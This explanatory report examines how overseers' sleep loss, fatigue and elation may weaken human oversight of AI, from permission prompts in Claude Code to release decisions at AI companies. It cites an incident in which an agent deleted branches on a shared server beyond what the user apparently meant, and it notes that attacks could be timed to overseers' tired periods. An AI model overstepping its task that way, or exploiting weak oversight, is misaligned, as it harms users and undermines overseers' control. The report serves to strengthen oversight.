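# The condition of human overseers and the reliability of AI oversight

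## What is an overseer's condition, and why might it be a hidden variable?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system, or make decisions about it, and have the power to step in and prevent harm. Governments and AI companies rely on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, leave deployment decisions largely to their own executives.

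An approver is a person who must say yes before an AI system acts or before a company deploys a model. Like anyone else, approvers are sometimes short of sleep, exhausted or elated by good news. If these passing states change how well they judge danger, the protection an approver gives may vary from day to day, even with the same training and the same stop button.

### Action approvals and release decisions

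An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user's yes or no to a single proposed step is an action approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An approver has to notice from the text of the command that it would delete the branches on the server.

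Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that permission requests present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, and that users approve 97% of them. The company suspects that many people click by reflex, and it links this habit to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

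Software has begun to do some of this work. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated classifier the default approver for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People therefore have fewer approvals to make, and the ones left to them are probably harder.

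A release decision is an organisation's decision to deploy a model, either internally or to the public. A few people make this decision using long documents. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

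OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that "human oversight" usually refers to people who watch a system while it runs. A release decision comes earlier, but it also involves someone who weighs evidence of danger and can say no. An executive deciding on a release has time to sleep on it, ask for another test or call a colleague, whereas a developer with a prompt on the screen often wants to get on with the job. But one mistaken release can affect every user of the model.

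### What "condition" covers

An approver's condition is their temporary state, as distinct from their skill or character. It can change within hours, while skill takes months to change. People often describe much of it as being "tired", a word that covers several states with different causes and remedies.

Sleepiness is the urge to fall asleep. It builds up with hours awake, rises and falls with the body clock, and only sleep properly removes it. Mental fatigue is the worn-out feeling and reluctance to keep making an effort that follow long, demanding mental work. A developer who slept nine hours and has since reviewed two hundred commands may be fatigued but not sleepy. A rest or a change of task may be enough to restore them.

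Mood is a background feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, that can last for hours and need not be about anything. An emotion, such as fear of a failed launch, is briefer and is about something specific. Mood and emotion together make up a person's affective state. Arousal is how activated the body and mind are, on a scale from drowsy to agitated, and it varies separately from how pleasant a mood is. Contentment and elation are both pleasant, but elation, the energetic good mood that follows a success, comes with high arousal, as does panic.

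These states can also occur together. An engineer whose model has just passed a hard test at three in the morning may be short of sleep, mentally fatigued and elated, yet feel wide awake. To choose a remedy, an organisation needs to know which state it is dealing with, because a break from the screen relieves fatigue but doesn't make up for lost sleep. Researchers also have difficulty separating these states. An experiment that keeps people up all night doing tedious tests changes their sleepiness, their fatigue and quite possibly their mood, and any of these could cause a drop in performance.

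### Where a temporary state enters

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four requirements a person must meet for their oversight to reduce risk. They need causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, for instance with a working stop button. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and which action would avert it. They need self-control, which is the ability to choose any course open to them and carry it through. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk and giving it proper weight against other interests.

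Temporary states most clearly affect oversight through self-control. Sterz and colleagues list severe sleep deprivation, the influence of substances and an active seizure as reasons why an overseer might lack it. Their table of things that help or hinder oversight also shows exhaustion as an obstacle to self-control, epistemic access and fitting intentions, though their text explains only its effect on the first two. Exhaustion does not reduce causal power, since a stop button works just as well when a tired person presses it, so an inspection of the button and the access rights would find nothing wrong.

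Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. It follows that an approver too sleep-deprived to have self-control is not fully responsible for what they approve, even if the organisation put their name on the approval to make someone responsible.

Ditz and colleagues, several of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, adopted the same four requirements for a threat model, a structured search for the points at which an attacker could defeat a system. They treat the oversight process, including the people in it, as another target, and they name fatigue and intoxication as states that may impair a person's ability to oversee. An overseer's condition therefore matters for security planning, because an attacker who cannot disable the stop button could still time the attack for when the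 overseer is tired.

Both papers reason from what oversight requires, and neither measures how much a given state matters. "Exhaustion" as Sterz and colleagues define it could be sleepiness, mental fatigue or both. Their list of personal factors, which they do not present as complete, omits mood. In milder cases, such as after five hours of sleep or wonderful news, an approver can still choose any option and act on it, and so has self-control by the definition. But how clearly they see danger, or how much of it they will accept, may have changed. Sterz and colleagues allow for this by treating effectiveness as a matter of degree, but they do not offer a way to measure it.

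### Misses, false alarms and the stopping threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions that people make on noisy evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces its modern form to statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for people who look for errors in AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in.

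An approver can err by approving a dangerous command (a miss) or stopping a safe one (a false alarm). The theory assumes that each command gives the approver an impression of danger. Dangerous commands give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so some safe commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look harmless. The approver's sensitivity, written d′, is how well they tell dangerous commands from safe ones, measured as the distance between the two average impressions in standard deviations. The stopping threshold is how strong an impression must be before the approver stops the command.

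In an illustrative example, safe cases score around 0 and dangerous ones around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the approver stops anything above 1.0. The threshold is then one standard deviation below the average dangerous case and one above the average safe case. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation from the mean on a given side, so the approver misses about 16% of dangerous cases and stops about 16% of safe ones.

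The approver's condition could worsen in either of two ways. In the first, sensitivity falls to 1, so dangerous cases make a weaker impression and score around 1. The threshold does not change, so half of these cases now fall below it and misses rise to 50%. In the second, sensitivity does not change, but the approver wants more evidence before objecting, so the threshold rises to 1.5. Misses rise to about 31%, while false alarms fall to about 7%.

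| Approver | Misses | False alarms | Correct answers if 1 request in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, threshold 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 84.1% |
| Sensitivity 1, threshold 1.0 | 50% | 16% | 83.8% |
| Sensitivity 2, threshold 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 93.1% |

A manager would be likely to see the last column, which is badly misleading. Dangerous requests are so rare that an approver who said yes to everything would be right 99% of the time, and a loss of sensitivity that triples the misses lowers the approver's overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. The higher threshold nearly doubles the misses but makes the approver look better. This person refuses about 73 requests in a thousand instead of 165, so colleagues wait less, and most of the refusals that were avoided would have been mistakes.

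In Wixted's example of a memory test, one participant gets 84% of the answers right and another 74%, yet both have a sensitivity (d′) of 2. They differ only in how readily they call a face familiar. The percentage correct mixes sensitivity with response bias, a leaning towards one answer. To separate them, a tester needs to know what share of dangerous cases and what share of safe cases the approver stops. Each rate converts to a z-score, its position on the normal curve in standard deviations, and d′ is the difference between the two. For the approver in the first row, the rates of 84% and 16% become +1 and −1, which gives a d′ of 2. Anthropic's figure of 97% approvals cannot be split in this way, so it could come from a careful reviewer of almost entirely harmless requests or from someone who never reads them.

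The two kinds of decline call for different responses. If only the threshold has moved, a firm rule about when to stop a request could in principle move it back, and the approver would be as good as before. If sensitivity has fallen, adjusting the threshold to reduce misses also stops more safe requests. With a d′ of 1, an approver can bring misses back down to 16% only by stopping everything that scores above 0, including half of all safe requests.

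Langer and colleagues expect factors in the person, the task and the system to affect both sensitivity and response bias, so a single state could well worsen both. The arithmetic also depends on the two groups of cases varying equally, and Wixted cautions that real data often don't meet this assumption. For example, dangerous commands might range from obvious to nearly invisible. Other measures exist for data with unequal variation.

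### What makes the variable hidden

A hidden variable here is a factor that changes how often oversight fails but that nobody records or allows for. Suppose a company tests its approver on ordinary days and finds the 16% miss rate from the example. On one day in ten, however, the approver has a sensitivity of 1 and misses half of the dangerous requests. If dangerous requests come evenly throughout the year, the true miss rate is about 19%, three points higher than the company thinks. The company might reasonably decide that other problems matter more than this difference.

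But dangerous requests may not be spread evenly across days. The last nights before a launch could be both the most tiring and the busiest with risky changes. If half of the dangerous requests arrive on the bad days, the true miss rate is about 33%, double the measured one. A second approver who worked the same nights may also add less protection than the company expects. The harm from a hidden variable therefore depends on how bad the bad days are, how common they are, and whether dangerous requests tend to arrive on them, none of which can be learned from an average error rate measured on ordinary days.

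Organisations that follow current guidance are also unlikely to collect information about an overseer's condition. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight. Its entries on overseers cover their abilities, authority, responsibility and intentions, but not their state at the time. The framework does discuss how poorly people sustain attention during long periods of passive monitoring, but as a general human limit rather than something that varies from day to day.

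An organisation could at least try to fill the gap for action approvals, because a busy approver answers enough requests for someone to compare their good days with their bad ones. Release decisions are too few for that. At two to four Risk Reports a year, an executive needs two and a half to five years to rule on ten. Wixted notes that the formula for d′ breaks down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily with few trials. An executive who has approved three releases without a disaster may have excellent judgement, or may never have faced a dangerous model.

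## What does lost sleep do to the judgement of risk?

Sleep is one of the easier parts of an approver's condition to study, because a researcher can limit it and test the same person rested and unrested. In sleep deprivation experiments, people stay awake for a whole night or longer. In sleep restriction experiments, they sleep too little, perhaps four or five hours, on one night or several. Deprivation and restriction both clearly harm simple attention, but their effect on the judgement of risk, which matters most for an approver, is much harder to determine.

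### Attention

The usual test of attention after sleep loss is the psychomotor vigilance task. A person watches a screen, often for ten minutes, and presses a button as soon as a signal appears. The signals come at irregular intervals of a few seconds and responding takes no thought, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the person is paying attention. A lapse is a very slow response, defined in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) as one that takes more than half a second.

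One short night is enough to lower scores on tests of attention. Wüst and colleagues, in *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024), combined 44 studies that gave people two to six hours to sleep. According to Munz (2024), in *Limited Association Between 1-Night Sleep Restriction and Cognitive Performance*, the studies covered 1,087 people, who slept just over four hours on the short night, compared with just over eight on a normal one. After the short night, they reacted about 29 milliseconds more slowly in tests of sustained attention and had about 2.7 more lapses. Each difference is roughly half a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal curve, that puts the average short sleeper level with a rested person at the 31st percentile.

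A 29-millisecond delay is irrelevant to someone reading a command on a screen. The lapses matter more, because an approver whose attention drops for a moment can miss the one word that makes the command dangerous.

Wüst and colleagues found no significant effect on choice reaction time (how quickly people pick between several responses), working memory or the ability to hold back a response. But this is weak evidence that one short night leaves these abilities intact, because only five studies had tested working memory and seven had tested holding back a response. The true slowing in attention may also be smaller than 29 milliseconds, because the published studies leaned towards larger slowing.

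A whole night without sleep does more damage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on people who went without sleep for up to 48 hours. Lapses in simple attention increased by 0.78 standard deviations. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by only 0.13, which could be due to chance.

Researchers have offered three explanations for why sleep loss harms performance on dull tasks so much more than on hard ones. The first is that an interesting task holds a tired person's attention, while a monotonous one needs constant effort. If so, a tired overseer is more likely to mishandle the two-hundredth permission prompt of the day than a difficult memo about a model's safety. The second is that sleep loss specifically weakens the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control,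 in which case the memo's reader could judge badly even while feeling alert. The third is that nearly all thinking depends on staying attentive, so everything eventually declines together. Lim and Dinges regard the three as compatible. Their analysis cannot show how sleep loss affects decisions, because they left out experiments on decision-making, which they found too varied to combine.

### Holding back a habitual response

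An approver who says yes to almost every request has to interrupt a habit to say no. Psychologists call the ability to do this inhibitory control and usually measure it with one of two tasks. In a go/no-go task, a person presses a button for most letters but must not press it when, for example, an X appears. In a stop-signal task, a signal to cancel arrives after the person has started to respond, and researchers estimate how long cancelling takes.

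*A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 studies with 712 healthy adults. Sleep loss worsened performance by about 0.48 standard deviations on both tasks. The stop-signal figure comes from only eight results, and it falls to 0.36 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. Seventeen of the 24 studies also lacked proper randomisation, so practice or differences between groups could account for some of the effect. Wüst and colleagues found no significant loss of inhibition, which may be because they looked only at single short nights, whereas Choong and colleagues included whole nights without sleep.

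A nap may not be enough to restore decision-making after a sleepless night. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026), Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues kept 40 volunteers awake for 40 hours, gave them three hours in bed, and the next night gave them eight. Each morning at ten they took a test of quick decisions, the hardest of which required them to respond only to pictures that met two criteria. Errors rose after the sleepless night and remained high after three hours in bed. A model of the decision process showed that the volunteers also gathered information from the harder pictures more slowly after both nights. Both effects disappeared after the eight-hour night.

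These tasks most closely resemble a permission prompt when the approver clicks by reflex. An approver who reads the command first has several seconds to change their mind, far longer than any go/no-go task allows.

### Mood and emotion

On average, sleep loss lowers positive mood, although people sometimes describe the small hours before a deadline as giddy or euphoric. *Sleep loss and emotion*, by Palmer, Bower and colleagues, covers 154 experimental studies from more than fifty years, with 5,717 people in all. Every form of sleep loss reduced positive mood, by between 0.27 and 1.14 standard deviations, and raised symptoms of anxiety by about 0.6. The results for negative mood were mixed and depended on the kind of sleep loss.

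Much milder sleep loss can have a similar effect. Saksvik-Lehouillier, Saksvik and colleagues (2020), in *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, asked 52 young adults to sleep two hours less than usual for three nights at home. They became more impulsive and their positive mood fell. So if an engineer is elated at three in the morning after a successful test, the elation probably comes from the test rather than the late hour.

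The emotional effects of lost sleep could make an approver either more or less cautious. Anxiety might make a person quicker to stop a risky action. But Palmer and colleagues also found that sleep loss blunts arousal in response to emotional material, by between 0.20 and 0.53 standard deviations, and a person who reacts less strongly to an alarming test result might give it less weight. They did not study decisions, so we don't know which effect would be stronger.

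### Gambling after a sleepless night

Most experiments on risk use gambles for money, because the researcher then knows the odds and the stakes. In *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007), Venkatraman and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 young adults as they gambled after 24 hours awake. When the volunteers took the riskier option, the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was more active than when they were rested. When they lost, two regions that respond to bad outcomes were less active. The response to losses was also weaker in a second experiment, in which 13 volunteers only watched the outcomes of a computer's choices. Venkatraman and colleagues concluded that sleepless people expect more from a gamble and feel its losses less. However, they inferred this from brain activity, and the nucleus accumbens also responds to things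 other than expected winnings.

In 2011 the group looked for the same tilt in people's choices. According to Duke Health's *Sleep-Deprived People Make Risky Decisions Based on Too Much Optimism*, 29 volunteers with an average age of 22 made a series of economic decisions twice, at 8 a.m. after a normal night's sleep and at 6 a.m. after a night without sleep. Without sleep they tended to favour choices that increased their gains over choices that reduced their losses, although not all of them did. The shift did not depend on how much their attention had declined, so Venkatraman warned that measures that improve alertness might not correct it. The sessions took place at different times of the morning, so the body clock may also have contributed.

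A larger imaging study, from the University of Ottawa and the University of Pennsylvania in 2023, supports only part of this account. It tested 56 healthy adults after one sleepless night on a version of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a virtual balloon adds money that is lost if the balloon bursts. Brain responses to losses were weaker without sleep, as in 2007, but so were responses to wins. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025), a review of 25 articles with 2,276 participants, reports that the volunteers took no more risk than when rested. In rested volunteers, activity in the insula, a region that responds to bad outcomes, was associated with a lower appetite for risk, but this association disappeared after the sleepless night.

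The other balloon experiments also disagree with one another. Among those that Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues list, Lei and colleagues (2017) tested 32 people after 36 to 40 hours awake and reported signs that they were more willing to take risks. Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues (2024) found that 13 people took less risk after 29.5 hours awake than they had around midday before the sleepless night. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, 23 people pumped and burst about as many balloons as before, but they responded in about half the time, averaging 367 milliseconds instead of 738.

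Release decisions are slow and deliberate, and their closest laboratory equivalent is in *Effects of Total and Partial Sleep Deprivation on Reflection Impulsivity and Risk-Taking* (2020). In two experiments, young adults each took the same two tests when rested and when short of sleep. One test measured how much information they gathered before deciding, and the other measured how much risk they would accept in a card game. The 32 people who missed one whole night of sleep showed no overall change on either test. The 42 who slept five hours a night for five nights gathered less information and took more risk.

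In both experiments, the people who had been careful when rested changed most after losing sleep. The most thorough relied on less evidence, and the most cautious made riskier choices. That would be worrying in a safety team, which presumably selects for caution. But part of the pattern may be regression to the mean, because people who score at the extreme in one session tend to score nearer the average in another, whether or not they have slept.

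Overall, the research suggests that people take more risks after losing sleep. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues found that nearly all the articles they reviewed reported either more risk-taking or no significant change. But counting studies gives a study of thirteen people the same weight as one of several hundred, and journals are often more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't.

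### Wanting risk and misreading it

One reason for the disagreement is that a person can make more risky choices without wanting more risk. They may simply be worse at telling a good gamble from a bad one. Researchers can separate the two with a computational model, which estimates how a person arrives at a choice from the pattern of their answers. A common version gives the probability of taking a gamble as

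P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of gamble − value of safe option)))

The number β measures how closely a person's choices follow the value of the options. A person with a large β nearly always takes the better option, and a person with a β of zero chooses at random.

Suppose the better option is always worth one unit more than the worse one, and losing a night's sleep lowers β from 2 to 1. The person then picks the better option 73% of the time instead of 88%. If the gamble is the better option in half the trials, the extra mistakes in each direction cancel out, so the person still takes half the gambles and an experimenter who counts only risky choices sees no effect. But if only one gamble in ten is worth taking, the same loss of sleep raises the share of gambles taken from about 20% to 32%. This looks like a greater appetite for risk, although the person's preferences have not changed.

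*The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025), a review of research methods, argues that overall scores often hide changes of this kind. It reanalysed published data with a computational model and found that sleep loss made people less sensitive to value and their choices noisier. *Human risk taking and metabolic state* (Geysen, Brands and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 40 young men, who chose between a certain €20 and a chance of winning up to €80. The median share of risky choices was 44% after a sleepless night and 38% when rested. The data were about twice as likely if sleep made no difference to risk taking as if it did, but this evidence is too weak to rule out an effect. The only change the researchers considered credible was a small increase in the randomness of the men's choices.

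In signal detection terms, noisier choices are more like a loss of sensitivity than a shift in the stopping threshold, so a stricter rule about when to stop would not restore a tired approver's judgement.

People may also use different information when they are tired. Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, found that one sleepless night did not change volunteers' attitudes to uncertainty or loss, but that they relied less on the complex information needed to find the best option and more on simpler information that identified an acceptable one. A tired reader of a long risk report might similarly check that each test is marked as passed without asking how the results fit together.

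In many gambling tasks, people learn from each result which choices pay. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* points out that a person who reacts weakly to losses will learn more slowly to avoid them, and that this can look like a liking for risk. In its own experiment, which gave no feedback, two nights of short sleep did not change how much people gambled. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide some direct support for this explanation in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*. They kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them play a dice game. The students' choices became riskier, and they made poorer use of losses, though they still made good use of wins. Oversight of AI offers little immediate feedback, good or bad, since the harm from a bad approval may surface weeks later or in someone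 else's system. Poorer use of losses may therefore matter less at the moment of approval than afterwards, when a team reviews its near misses.

Differences between tasks explain only some of the conflicting results. Studies also differ in how much sleep people lose, from one extra hour awake on several nights to two days with no sleep. Losing more sleep is not always worse. In the 2020 experiments, five short nights had a larger overall effect than one sleepless night. Most samples in the review by Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues had fewer than 75 people, which makes both false positives and missed effects likely. Some effects may also differ between groups. Ferrara and colleagues (2015) tested 32 people and found that after losing sleep, men took more risk and women took less. If that difference holds up, a small study's result could depend on its mix of men and women.

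### Weeks of short sleep

A launch sprint is more likely to mean several weeks of six-hour nights than one night without sleep. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* credits much of the seminal research on repeated short nights to psychologist David Dinges's group. One of the group's experiments included 48 healthy adults. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, while others went three nights without sleep for comparison.

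Performance on every task kept declining in the four-hour and six-hour groups, and by the end they did as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours, about two hours beyond that level, which adds up to about 30 extra hours over 14 days. For someone who spends four hours in bed, the total is about 58.

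The participants' own ratings of sleepiness, however, jumped after the first short nights and then rose only slightly, and they differed little between the six-hour and four-hour groups. Wüst and colleagues found, by contrast, that felt sleepiness rose by about one standard deviation after a single short night, twice as much as attention declined. A person is likely to notice one bad night, but after two weeks of short sleep, being somewhat tired may have come to seem normal.

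Later studies only partly support this gap. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men rated their sleepiness at 3.2 before a week of short nights, 4.7 after four nights and 4.7 after seven. The increase was clear in the morning but not significant in the evening, when people trying to finish a release may well be at work. However, *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes an experiment by Lo and colleagues in which sleepiness built up strongly from the second short night onwards. The ratings also measure only sleepiness, so a person who reports feeling only moderately sleepy might still admit that their judgement was poor if a researcher asked.

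People also differ widely in how much sleep loss impairs them. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, present evidence that this vulnerability is a stable trait, so people who cope badly once tend to cope badly again. Some executives who say they manage well on five hours are presumably right, while others have got used to performing worse. Executives may not be able to tell which group they are in from how sleepy they feel.

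Long sleep at the weekend does not necessarily reverse the effects of short sleep during the week. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment by Banks and colleagues in which people spent four hours a night in bed for five nights, then up to ten hours on a recovery night. The longer they slept, the better they could stay awake and do simple mental tasks. Attention, felt sleepiness and mood did not recover in the same way. Millions of people follow this cycle of short weekday nights and long weekend ones, but researchers have rarely studied it.

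### The sleepy judges

Judges are experienced professionals who make serious decisions with time to think, so evidence about them would be particularly useful here. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (2017), Cho, Barnes and Guanara claimed to have found such evidence in the US federal courts. They used the spring clock change, which shortens one weekend night by an hour, as a natural experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*, they drew on earlier studies which had found that people short of sleep weigh risks less well, struggle to control their emotions and act more impulsively. In records from 1992 to 2003, sentences on the Monday after the change were about 5% longer than those on the previous and following Mondays. The researchers estimated that so large a difference had only a 0.5%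 probability of arising by chance.

The legal scholar Holger Spamann reanalysed the data in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (Spamann, 2018), a reply published in the same journal as the original article. In an earlier version (Spamann, 2017), he objected that the finding concerned only one measure of harshness and that a second measure gave the opposite result. Even on the first measure, he argued, the effect was statistically significant only because Cho and colleagues had transformed a variable and left out some cases, choices he considered neither transparent nor theoretically sound. With better methods, he found no significant effect of sleepy Mondays in those years.

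Spamann's criticism is convincing, and the original result should carry little weight. The clock change was also not a strong test. Penn Today's *Monday after daylight saving time sees drop in assaults* puts the lost sleep at 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers it covers found that assaults fell on the Monday after the change, and one of them suggested that tired people might be too lethargic to act on their irritation. If losing up to an hour of sleep makes some people less aggressive, it is hard to see why it should reliably make judges harsher. The study's failure leaves open what several weeks of short nights would do to a judge or an executive.

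### From the laboratory to a release decision

The typical volunteer in these experiments is healthy, in their early twenties and playing for small sums. Palmer and colleagues excluded pilots, soldiers and medical staff because their work disrupts their sleep. The few studies of professionals in the review by Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues report worse decisions. Quan and colleagues (2023) followed 60 surgeons with an average age of 48, whose decision-making was rated lower after night work. Peng and colleagues (2022) found that 107 nurses did worse on a gambling task and a test of decision-making competence after a night shift than after a day shift. Expertise evidently does not make people immune, but night work also brings fatigue and a disturbed body clock, so lost sleep may not be the only cause of the decline in these studies.

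Some features of a release decision should protect it from the effects of lost sleep. Nobody has to respond within half a second, and readers who lose concentration can reread what they missed. The subject is absorbing, at least for people who have spent months on the model, and a sleepless night impairs reasoning less than it impairs vigilance.

The few experiments on repeated short nights are less reassuring. The 2020 experiments found greater haste and risk-taking. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues also list a study by Lim and colleagues (2024) in which people had to combine two sources of information to judge a probability. They did this less well after four nights with four hours in bed, while a single sleepless night made no significant difference. Assessing a risk report is mostly a matter of weighing several pieces of evidence against one another. In another study on the list, by Dickinson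 and Masclet (2023), 237 people slept at home for a week. Those limited to five or six hours a night cheated more in two tests of honesty than those who slept eight or nine. McElroy and Dickinson (2019), however, gave 140 people a set of complex decisions after a similar week and found a decline on only one, and only in people tested at the wrong time of day for their body clock.

All of these experiments tested individuals, whereas several people normally decide on a release together. A colleague may catch what a tired reviewer overlooks, but this protection weakens when everyone has the same impairment at once. Suppose that any one of three reviewers can stop a release, and that each misses 16% of dangerous cases when rested and 50% when short of sleep. These rates come from the earlier illustration, and no experiment has measured them in real reviewers. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent,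 all three miss the danger in about 0.4% of cases when rested, 1.3% when one is tired, and 12.5% when all are tired. Real reviewers read the same documents and listen to one another, so their mistakes will overlap more than independent mistakes would, even when they are rested.

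## Do excitement and success make people accept more risk?

Good news, like lost sleep, can change an approver's condition. Good news is common around a launch, and an organisation may have to decide whether to release a model days or hours after the model has done surprisingly well on a test.

Psychologists call a feeling integral if it concerns the decision itself, such as excitement about the model under review, and incidental if it comes from somewhere else, such as a football result or a sunny morning. Most of the experiments use incidental feelings, because a researcher can produce them with a film clip or a small gift without changing the facts of the decision. An approver's excitement about a launch, however, is mostly integral.

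### Four theories

According to the affect heuristic, people use their feelings as a shortcut when they judge risk, so something that feels good seems both safer and more beneficial. An elated approver would therefore see less danger in the same evidence. If elation weakens every impression of danger equally, it has the same effect as a higher stopping threshold.

According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, feelings can also drive a choice directly, even when they conflict with the person's own estimate of the risk. Someone may know that flying is safe and still be too afraid to board. An elated approver might estimate a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm, the same as they would have the day before, and sign anyway. In that case, asking approvers to write down their estimates would not reveal the problem.

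The psychologist Alice Isen's mood maintenance theory predicts the opposite, that happy people will avoid risks that could lead to a serious loss. According to the theory, they want to stay happy, and a loss would spoil their good mood as well as take whatever they had staked.

According to appraisal theory, an emotion's effect on risk-taking depends on more than whether it is pleasant. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* describes Lerner and Keltner's version, in which each emotion affects how certain and controllable events seem. Fear makes events seem uncertain and hard to control, so people become more cautious. Anger is just as unpleasant and intense, but it makes events seem certain and controllable, so people take more risk. Happiness resembles anger in this respect and should make people more optimistic.

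There is fairly good evidence that people are more cautious when they are afraid. Across 68 samples with 9,544 people, fear and anxiety were associated with fewer risky choices and higher estimates of risk. The average correlation was 0.22, which is small to moderate, and it varied widely between studies. A reviewer frightened by a test result is probably somewhat more likely to stop a release, whether or not the fear is justified.

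### Good moods and real losses

In 1983, Johnson and Tversky used a newspaper article to change people's moods, then asked them to judge various risks. *Influence of Positive Affect on the Subjective Utility of Gains and Losses* (Isen, Nygren and Ashby, 1988) reports that the participants in a good mood thought bad events less likely, and good events more likely, than a comparison group did. This fits the affect heuristic, but the events were fairly rare and nobody had to act on the estimates.

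In Isen's own experiments, people had something to lose. In one, students played roulette with points that represented the course credit they were earning for taking part. Students who had received a small gift just beforehand bet more than the others when they had an 83% chance of winning, but less when they had a 17% chance. In another, happy students required a higher chance of winning than the others did before they would bet all ten of their chips at once.

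Researchers ran the 1988 experiment to find the reason. Of 110 students, 53 received a small bag of candy before choosing between pairs of gambles, again for points that they believed represented their credit. Every outcome had a 50% chance, and a computer varied the amounts until the student found the two gambles equally attractive. The researchers used these matched gambles to calculate how bad losses of different sizes felt. Losing about 70 points felt as bad to the students who received candy as losing about 86 did to the others. Over the whole range of losses, the students without candy had to lose roughly 15% to 25% more points to feel equally bad, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they valued gains.

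A good mood therefore seems to have two opposing effects. In an earlier study, Nygren and Isen found that happy people thought losing less likely but still avoided losses in their bets. A calculation shows why the net effect is hard to predict. Suppose an approver values a successful release at +10 and a harmful one at −100, and sees an 8% chance of harm. The expected value is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = +1.2, so the approver approves the release.

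| Approver's state | Chance of harm | Value of harm | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8% | −100 | +1.2 | Release |
| Elated, harm feels 20% worse | 8% | −120 | −0.4 | Stop |
| Elated, harm seems less likely | 6% | −100 | +3.4 | Release |
| Elated, both effects | 6% | −120 | +2.2 | Release |

The 20% is in line with the 1988 experiment, but the fall from 8% to 6% is invented, and a smaller fall could reverse the last decision. Isen and colleagues add that happy people had shown this caution only when the situation drew their attention to a possible loss. A risk report is designed to draw attention to possible losses, but a permission prompt in the middle of a project that is going well often doesn't.

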